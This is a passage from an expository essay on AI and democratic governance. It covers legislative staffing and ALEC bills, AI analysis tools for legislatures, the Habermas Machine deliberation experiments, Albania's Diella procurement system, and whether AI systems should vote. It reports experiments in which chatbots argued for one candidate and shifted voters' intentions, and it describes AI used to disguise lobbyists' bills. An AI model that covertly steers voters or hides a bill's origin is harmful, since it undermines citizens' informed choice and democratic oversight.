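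The model predicts about two ALEC bills in the state whose legislators spent the most time on policy and 14 in the state where they spent the least. The median state enacted three. A one-standard-deviation increase in professionalism was associated with nearly two fewer bills. The index can't separate the effect of pay from that of staff, but in another version of the model, higher spending per legislator, excluding salaries, was also associated with fewer bills.

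Capacity mattered most where legislators already favoured business. In the most conservative state, the model predicts 11 more ALEC bills at the lowest level of professionalism than at the highest. In the most liberal state, the difference is three, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The pattern was similar among 1,236 individual legislators in ten states. Those with no committee leadership role took about 17 percent of their bills from ALEC, compared with 7 percent for those with three or more. These results fit Hall and Deardorff's theory that free help goes to allies who are short of time.

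Virginia enacted 21 ALEC bills, the most of any state. In 1981 one of its legislators complained of having to consider more than 1,600 bills in five weeks, which is less than seven and a half minutes per bill at 40 hours a week. In 2013 another Virginia legislator, Patrick Hope, said that fellow progressives sometimes introduced ALEC bills without realising what the bills would do to workers.

The study shows a correlation, and Hertel-Fernandez acknowledges that he could not test what the same legislature would have done with more staff. States that prefer small legislatures may also want business-friendly laws for reasons his measure of ideology missed. Committee chairs have more staff, but they are also more senior and may have bills of their own to promote. The list came from ALEC, which might have exaggerated its success, although he matched nearly all of its bills in ten states to real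 laws.

The political scientist Lynda Powell argues the opposite, that interest groups have more influence in professional legislatures, where a seat is worth more and campaigns cost more. She and Hertel-Fernandez could both be right, because a good research staff reduces a legislator's need for free drafts but not for donations. Hertel-Fernandez's results are persuasive about drafts but don't show that professional legislatures are less open to business influence overall.

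In a later paper, *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin compared nearly 1,000 leaked proposals with state bills from 1995 to 2013. They estimated that legislators derived 10,370 bills from the proposals and enacted 1,573 of them.

### Term limits and the governor

Term limits provide another test, because they remove experienced legislators whether or not the legislature is working well. Twenty-one states adopted them in the early 1990s. In 2002 John Carey, Richard Niemi, Lynda Powell and Gary Moncrief surveyed legislators in all 50 states. They concluded that term limits had increased the influence of governors and state agencies and weakened committee chairs and party leaders. Thad Kousser also found, in a 2005 book on term limits, that governors became stronger in budget negotiations.

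Many opponents had expected lobbyists to gain the most, since new legislators would depend on their knowledge. The evidence is mixed. Some lobbyists said their work had become harder because they had to keep building relationships with newcomers, some of whom distrusted them.

Legislators' impressions are an imperfect measure of influence, and term limits were often introduced alongside other changes. In California, the 1990 ballot measure that imposed them also cut the legislature's budget by 38 percent, so the legislature lost both experience and staff. Still, the studies suggest that a legislature without expertise may lose as much influence to the executive as to business.

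### What cheap analysis could change

AI could give part-time legislators help that only large legislatures have been able to afford. In 2012 Gene Whisnant, a state representative in Oregon, had two staff: his wife, who worked half-time, and an aide who worked three days a week outside the session. A capable AI system could read every bill overnight for a legislator like him and explain how each would change existing law. If AI gave an office the equivalent of 1,000 hours of staff work a month instead of 100, the office would have much less use for 20 hours of help from a lobbyist.

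Lobbyists have AI too, so a trade association could write a different bill for each of the 50 states, tailored to its sponsor. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin could trace business proposals because bills shared their wording or ideas, but AI could reword each bill and make the connection harder to find. It could also produce so many plausible bills and amendments that legislators would rely entirely on software to identify the ones that mattered.

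Whoever supplies that software could then influence what legislators notice. AI companies have a direct interest in bills that regulate them, so a legislature that used one company's model to analyse such a bill would risk information capture. Borrowing the executive's system might be cheaper, but it would bring back the problem Bartlett described, because the department that wanted the money would also supply the analysis of whether to spend it.

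Legislatures have begun to adopt AI. In September 2025 Speaker Mike Johnson announced that the US House would give thousands of staff access to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, which the House had banned in March 2024 over data security. Italy's Chamber of Deputies presented its own AI tools in July 2025, including one that helps draft amendments. GAO's acting head told senators in April 2026 that the agency would use more AI to improve efficiency, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Pledges Fraud Battle, Tech Advances With Higher 2027 Budget*. GAO's 2027 budget request included fewer staff.

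The United Arab Emirates has a more ambitious plan. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office that would use AI to help write laws, track their effects through court judgments and public services, and suggest amendments. The government expected to make laws up to 70 percent faster. The cabinet would therefore use its own system both to draft laws and to assess how well they worked. The country's Federal National Council can discuss bills but cannot block them, and a limited electorate chooses only half of its 40 members. An elected legislature elsewhere could still vote against its government's bills, but it would seldom find a reason to do so if it relied on the government's AI to understand them.

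### Whether lost expertise comes back

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* argues that an institution can go through a "capacity cascade", losing so much expertise that it never recovers. Each crisis pulls analysts away from long-term work, and those who wanted to do it leave. Rebuilding the staff would then mean paying people when AI already produces the reports. In the paper's simulation, the loss becomes irreversible within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if people have formal ways to contest decisions. Those figures come from the model's assumptions, and the paper does not measure the process in any real institution.

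Congress's experience supports only part of this argument. GAO built up a new science team after 2000, so recovery was possible, but it took far longer than closing OTA had. In 2004 the House rejected $30 million for a technology assessment centre at GAO. In 2019 the House approved $6 million to revive OTA, but the final budget left the money out. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it. The main obstacle has been a lack of political agreement, and there is little sign that Congress would have had trouble finding scientists.

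*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes how an organisation that replaces workers with AI could gradually lose its skill. Rohde presents it as a synthesis of other research, and the evidence is much stronger for some steps in the process than for others.

| Step in Rohde's account | Support |
|---|---|
| AI produces work that looks as good as a person's | Studies of programming |
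| Managers assume that it has replaced the skill behind the work | Argued from companies' statements |
| Organisations hire less and rely more on AI suppliers | Company announcements and news reports |
| Checking takes effort, and fewer juniors learn the job | Measured for checking code, argued for the loss of learning |
| Organisations and the wider economy become fragile | Argued |

Rohde relies partly on a 2025 trial by the research group METR, in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but thought they had worked faster. Today's tools are much better, so the slowdown is a poor guide to present performance. The trial also did not test whether people lose skill by using the tools.

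More direct evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. A 2025 study at four Polish centres compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28 percent of patients before and 22 percent after. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the centres may explain some of the fall. If doctors did lose skill through lack of practice, legislative staff might lose the ability to check budget estimates in the same way, but nobody has tested this in a legislature.

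### Keeping analysts and their skills

A legislature could buy and run its own AI system, with a nonpartisan office controlling its instructions. The law that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is a useful starting point, because it gave the parties equal numbers on OTA's governing board and entitled OTA to information from the executive branch. The minority party would also need to be able to use the system in private. Otherwise the majority's leaders could read the minority's questions and learn what it was planning.

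Legislators would still need analysts who could tell when the AI system had answered the wrong question. Twenty analysts at $200,000 each would cost $4 million a year, or 0.01 percent of a $40 billion state budget. Small states could share a team, but a mistake in a shared AI system might then affect all their legislatures at once.

*Policy myopia* proposes constitutionally protected budgets that only a supermajority could change. OTA closed because one year's budget ended its funding, so some protection makes sense. But guaranteed full funding would also have protected OTA if its critics had been right about its delays and bias. A better rule might limit cuts to 5 percent a year. An office would then keep about 90 percent of its budget after two years, by which time voters could have replaced the majority that wanted to close it. The limit would have to be in the constitution, because legislators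 could suspend an ordinary law in the same bill that made the cut. Alaska's legislature stopped following its dividend formula in much this way, while the constitutional protection for the fund's principal held.

Analysts also need practice without AI. Each year they could estimate the cost of several real bills before seeing the system's answer, and the office could publish both estimates. Two weeks of this a year would take about 4 percent of an analyst's working time. The FAA recommended similar practice for pilots in 2013, when it urged airlines to let them fly by hand more often because heavy use of automatic systems could weaken their skills. If AI became far more accurate than the analysts, the exercise would no longer improve the estimates, but it would still show whether anyone could do the work if the legislature had to switch the system off.

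### Laws that expire unless renewed

The philosopher William MacAskill wants major new institutions for governing AI to end unless governments reauthorise them. His example in *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* is Intelsat, the US-led project that built the first global communications satellite network. Intelsat began under interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent agreements started after five years, and the permanent agreements came into force four years later. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join.

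American states have long used expiry dates for government agencies, usually called sunset clauses. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about 35 states followed within a few years. Around a dozen later repealed or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few agencies. Texas kept its system and gave a commission its own staff to review agencies, generally every 12 years. The state has abolished roughly 40 agencies and reorganised many others.

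Congress often renews expiring laws or ignores the expiry date. In 2006 it made permanent 14 of the 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act that were about to expire. In 2024 it provided more than $500 billion for activities whose legal authorisation had expired. But sometimes a power does lapse, as one of the other two Patriot Act powers, which let investigators demand business records, did in 2020 when Congress and the president could not agree on renewing it.

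A deadline can also give power to anyone willing to let it pass. In 2017 the Texas lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, held up a bill that would have kept the state's medical board open, which forced a special session where he could pursue unrelated laws. Idaho's administrative rules expired each year unless the legislature renewed them. In 2019 the two chambers failed to agree, and more than 8,000 pages of rules expired. The governor then decided which ones to reissue, so a clause meant to give the legislature control over the executive had the opposite effect.

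A renewal clause for a government AI system would therefore need to specify what would replace the system if the legislature voted no. Hardly any legislator would dare to vote no if benefit payments would stop that day, but refusal would be a realistic choice if trained staff or another supplier's system could take over for six months. The legislature would also need its own analysts to review the system before the vote, because the agency using it could have the same AI write a persuasive case for renewal.

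## AI in public deliberation and the question of who votes

A legislature that relies on AI to understand bills still answers to voters, who have no research staff. Researchers and a few governments have begun using AI to help the public work out what it wants, by summarising thousands of opinions or finding wording that opponents can accept. If AI did all of this work, people would still have wishes and could still reject a proposal or vote a government out. The value of those powers would depend on whether people could tell that something had gone wrong, and on who else had a vote.

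### The Habermas Machine

The best-known experiment came from Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built an AI mediator from two language models. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people debating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Small groups of British residents, usually five people, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes:

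1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. One model drafts many possible group statements.
3. The other model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system holds a simulated election to choose which ones to show the group.
4. The people rank those drafts themselves and privately criticise the winner.
5. The system writes new drafts that take account of the criticism, and the people rank these too.
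6. They choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The simulated election uses a voting rule that prevents near-identical drafts from distorting the result. Suppose three of five people favour one position, and the model drafts three versions of it. In a simple first-choice vote, those three people might each pick a different version, so a statement that only two people liked would win.

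The experiments involved 5,734 people. In 75 groups, one member was trained to act as mediator and promised a bonus for each statement that the group liked best. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 percent of the time. The mediators weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that AI beats a skilled mediator. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries and no more likely to include the minority's view.

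Groups also moved closer to agreement. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average, but it did not rise in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. Human mediators' statements seemed to have a similar effect when groups preferred them to the machine's, so the cause may be private mediation, whether by a person or a machine.

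People who held the minority view made up 29 percent of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29 percent in the first statements and 36 percent in the revised ones. Even so, people moved towards the majority's position more often than away from it.

The last test was a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to match the British population, who met for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, and support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60 to 75 percent. Opinions on Brexit did not change. Unlike a real citizens' assembly, this one heard from no experts and had no stage for establishing facts. The Habermas Machine can't check facts either, so if all five members of a group believe something false, the group statement may repeat it.

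### Criticism and public use since 2024

Several critics object to the goal of the Habermas Machine more than to its performance. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises their arguments. Volpe points out that Habermas did not want deliberation to aim at consensus, so a system trained to maximise approval may work against his idea. Palomo Hernández argues that choosing what to maximise is already a political judgment. This criticism is fair for any council that treats a group statement as a decision. It matters less if the statement only records where people agree, which is closer to what Tessler and colleagues intended.

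*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up essay, notes that there has been relatively little empirical work on how well AI mediation systems perform. Public reluctance may limit their use. When Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch asked 1,850 Germans about deliberations run by people or by AI, respondents were less willing to join the AI version and expected it to be worse. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) notes that the study did not test any AI output, so it measured people's expectations rather than their experience.

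Local governments have used simpler tools with far more people. In early 2025, about 8,000 residents of the area around Bowling Green, Kentucky, used an online platform called Polis to vote on one another's ideas for the area's future. Google's Jigsaw unit then used AI to summarise roughly 4,000 ideas. The participants volunteered, so they may not have been typical of the area.

### What people contribute when AI writes the summary

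Results from the Habermas Machine suggest that people's criticism can supply information that a model's predictions miss. The machine drafted a statement it predicted participants would like, then revised it using their criticism. Participants preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time. In a separate test with 245 people, groups ranked revised statements higher when the machine had used their criticism than when it hadn't.

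Today's models are far stronger than the ones in this experiment and would presumably predict more of those objections. But some wishes may not exist until a person faces a choice. Goldstein and Salib, following the economist Friedrich Hayek, make this argument about markets, and it applies to politics too. A resident may not know whether she would give up a car park for a playground until somebody shows her the plan.

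*Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because reading, writing and returning to a discussion take more attention than most people can spare. This could include people who would otherwise have no say, such as a nurse who works nights. The risk is that a forecast of her consent replaces her actual consent. If her representative accepts a rent increase without asking her, she loses the chance to refuse. A government could also learn what citizens want by watching them, but that would not oblige it to provide it. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, warn that stronger surveillance could entrench authoritarian rule.

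People are also needed to notice a bad summary. In a group of five, each member can compare the statement with what they wrote. In Bowling Green, reading all 4,000 ideas at ten seconds each would take 11 hours, so a resident could easily check whether the summary included her own idea, but not whether it gave everyone else's the right weight. If the organisers publish every idea and every vote, an outside group can produce a rival summary with a different model, and residents can ask why the two differ.

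### Voters who predict and voters who remove

One traditional argument for democracy is that voters pool what they know. The Marquis de Condorcet gave it a mathematical form in 1785. Suppose a question has a right answer and each voter, judging independently, gets it right 60 percent of the time. A majority vote among three people is then right about 65 percent of the time, and among 101 people about 98 percent. If an AI system could answer such questions correctly 99 percent of the time, it would be right more often than the majority of the 101 voters. Goldstein and Salib accept that this argument for democracy weakens as AI systems get better at prediction.

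Goldstein and Salib put more weight on another of the voters' roles, removing governments that do badly. This takes far less expertise. Voters who can't find a flat can vote for somebody else without knowing which housing policy would work best. Goldstein and Salib think this role becomes more valuable in a future with more uncertainty and longer-lived rulers, because a bad policy could otherwise last much longer.

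Voters may need more knowledge to remove bad governments than is sometimes suggested. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue that voters punish governments for events nobody could control, such as droughts. Their most famous example is that shark attacks cost Woodrow Wilson votes in New Jersey in 1916, but Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall reanalysed it and found the evidence for it weak. Still, voters who can't tell whether a government is to blame for a problem will sometimes remove the wrong people.

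### If voters learn the news only through AI

People know firsthand things like whether their benefit arrived or how long they waited for a doctor, but they depend on others to learn whether the same thing is happening elsewhere and who caused it. Most Australians never received a Robodebt letter and learned about the scheme from the press.

Suppose a government does serious harm and 30 percent of voters feel it directly. The other 70 percent get their news from five AI assistants with equal shares, so each assistant informs 14 percent of the electorate. If two of the five report the harm, 58 percent of voters know about it and can vote the government out. If only one does, 44 percent know, and the government may survive. If everybody used the same assistant, its owner could decide whether most voters found out.

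Condorcet's calculation is also vulnerable to correlated failure. If all 101 voters take their opinion from one source that is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right 60 percent of the time, and adding more voters would not change that.

An AI assistant can influence an election openly. In experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots that argued for one of the leading candidates moved opposing voters' attitudes and voting intentions by about ten percentage points. Effects in a real campaign might be smaller because voters would also hear from the other side, but this protection would disappear if they all relied on the same assistant.

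People who lost their work would also lose some first-hand knowledge. The housing clerks knew about the hospital patients only because they were telephoning claimants. Surveys could replace part of this knowledge. A statistics office could ask 1,000 randomly chosen people every month whether their payments had arrived and whether they could see a doctor, and publish the answers. The margin of error would be about three percentage points, small enough to reveal a widespread failure. The office would need human interviewers and a budget that the government couldn't easily cut. People could then compare their own experience with everyone else's without relying on an AI system's account of how the country was doing.

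### Albania's AI minister

Voters also need to know whom to remove from office. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would become minister for public procurement and assess every bid for government contracts. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) quotes his promise of tenders "100% free of corruption". Diella had started as a chatbot that helped citizens use government services online. Its defenders argued that software has no relatives to favour. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) reports that the opposition asked whom the police would arrest if Diella helped commit fraud.

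Diella is not legally a minister. The presidential decrees that appointed the government made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, and 39 opposition members of parliament challenged the decrees. Albania's Constitutional Court rejected the challenge on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the court called Diella a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. The court reasoned that a technical tool cannot create, transfer or replace powers that the law gives to officials. It also wanted human oversight and a way to suspend such a system if somebody tampered with its data.

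ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* reports that the government won because the court lacked jurisdiction over the challenge, and that the court did not confirm the appointment was constitutional. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). Under the ruling, responsibility still stays with whichever official has the legal power to award the contract, which answers the opposition's question.

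Diella does not appear to have awarded any contracts. It has no staff or budget of its own, and in September 2026 the head of the procurement agency said the project was still in development and its technical specifications were only just complete (El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*). Charter97 (2026) cites a German Council on Foreign Relations analysis from December 2025 that credited Diella with more efficient and impartial procurement decisions. That assessment is hard to reconcile with the agency head's statement nine months later.

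Prosecutors have accused senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). El País (Uruguay) found no sign that anyone had used Diella itself in the alleged scheme, and the courts had not convicted anyone when 24 Orë's *OCCRP* (2026) covered the case. The accusations include kidnapping and intimidating a businessman to make him withdraw from a tender. Even perfectly fair software scoring of the remaining bids would not have revealed such coercion.

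An impartial evaluator also can't correct criteria that somebody has rigged. Suppose bid A costs €9 million and scores 60 for quality, while bid B costs €10 million and scores 90. Price is scored in proportion to the cheapest bid, so A gets 100 points for price and B gets 90. B wins by 90 points to 88 if price counts for 70 percent of the total, but A wins by 92 to 90 if it counts for 80 percent. An official who wanted A to win could choose the 80 percent weighting, and Diella would select A even if it scored both bids impartially.

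In November 2026 Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, for procurement. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports his promise that losing bidders will be able to check every page of the process by hand. This is probably the most useful safeguard in the plan, because they know the trade and have a reason to look for mistakes. They would need to see how officials chose the criteria as well as how the software applied them.

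### Votes that money can copy

Diella has an official title but no vote. Goldstein and Salib consider what would happen if AI systems could vote. Raising a new human voter takes about 18 years, and parents can't reliably choose the child's politics. A company, however, could copy an AI system in minutes and train it to pursue the company's interests.

Suppose ten million people vote in an election, and running an AI system that qualifies as a voter costs $100. Anyone with a little over $1 billion could outvote the entire human electorate. Reversing a 51 to 49 percent result would take just over 200,000 AI votes, or about $20 million. In the selectorate model, leaders provide public goods because they need the support of a large part of the public. A leader who could buy supporters this way would no longer have that reason. The Habermas Machine's voting rule protects against copied statements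 but not copied voters, so it would not prevent this.

Something similar happened in a 2018 referendum in Newark, Delaware, where one man legally cast 31 votes on behalf of 31 companies. The city later stopped companies from voting. The City of London also lets businesses appoint voters in its local elections, but the number depends on how many people work there, so a firm with 3,500 workers gets 79 voters. Adding workers is much harder than creating companies, though the rule would stop making sense for a firm that had automated its work.

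### Limits on AI votes

Goldstein and Salib suggest several limits on which AI systems could vote. The first would exclude any system built to follow the wishes of a particular person or company, because its vote would only duplicate that person's. The principle is sound, but it would be hard to apply, because a company could train its AI systems to share its opinions without instructing them how to vote. Britain used to exclude poor men from voting partly on the theory that landlords and employers would control their votes. The secret ballot, introduced in 1872, gave voters some protection from that pressure, but it would not protect an AI voter whose maker had already chosen its preferences.

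Another limit would cap AI systems' total share of the vote. If that share is *c* and all the AI voters support the same candidate, the candidate needs this share of the human vote to tie:

*h* = (0.5 − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

| AI share of all votes | Human support the AI-backed candidate needs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% |
| 5% | 47.4% |
| 10% | 44.4% |
| 20% | 37.5% |
| 33.3% | 25.0% |

Capping AI voters at 10 percent of the vote would stop them from outnumbering people, but by voting together they could still overturn a human majority of 55 to 45 percent. Companies could also compete to own most of the AI votes allowed under the cap.

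The law could also limit the copying of AI systems. Officials would then have to decide what counts as one system, and it isn't obvious whether a model that holds a million conversations at once is one voter or a million. They would also have to find unregistered copies, including those running abroad.

Goldstein and Salib's more unusual idea is to require that political views vary randomly whenever an AI system reproduces. If a million AI voters each had an even chance of supporting either party, their votes would nearly cancel out, leaving a typical margin of about a thousand votes. The rule would prevent vote buying by making AI votes almost irrelevant, at least until the AI voters began persuading one another. If the odds were uneven, whoever set them could decide close elections. Their alternative, building basic liberal values into every new AI system, raises the same problem, because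 someone has to choose the values.

Goldstein and Salib would put many of these rules in a constitution, as Alaska did to protect its oil fund, so that a temporary majority couldn't remove them. The rules should be in place before any AI system votes, because afterwards AI voters could help to repeal them. Requiring a majority of human voters for any change would prevent that. Goldstein and Salib expect all sides to prefer such limits if cheaters stand to lose a lot and nobody knows who would win. A company that expected to win would have less reason to agree.

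### Whether any AI system should vote

The best argument for giving AI systems a vote is that those who must obey the law should have some say in it. If AI systems can suffer or flourish, a government that ignores them may do them great harm. People have often been wrong about who deserved a vote. Blackstone, the eighteenth-century jurist, justified property qualifications for voting by saying they kept out people with no will of their own, which is close to what people now say about AI. A more practical argument is that AI agents with their own goals might cooperate more readily with a government in which they had a stake.

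The case for giving AI systems a vote depends on their having interests of their own, and nobody yet knows how to establish that. Goldstein and Salib leave the question open. Even if AI systems do have interests, the law could protect them in other ways. Children and foreign residents have legal rights without voting in national elections, and a public advocate could bring cases for AI systems if evidence of their interests emerged.

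Giving AI systems the vote too early may also be harder to correct than giving it too late. The new voters or their makers may be able to block any reversal, whereas people can still change a law that wrongly withholds the vote, though AI systems may suffer in the meantime, possibly in huge numbers. People who no longer had work to withhold would also have little leverage besides their votes, which every AI vote would dilute. For now, the case for keeping AI systems off the electoral roll is much stronger than the case for adding them.

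Even if AI systems were banned from voting, the company behind an assistant would control an election if most people asked that assistant how to vote and followed its advice. The law can't forbid people to take advice, and a good assistant may help a busy voter understand a ballot with twenty questions. But the law can require each person to vote personally and in secret, so that an AI representative can't vote for them and nobody can check whether they followed an assistant's advice.
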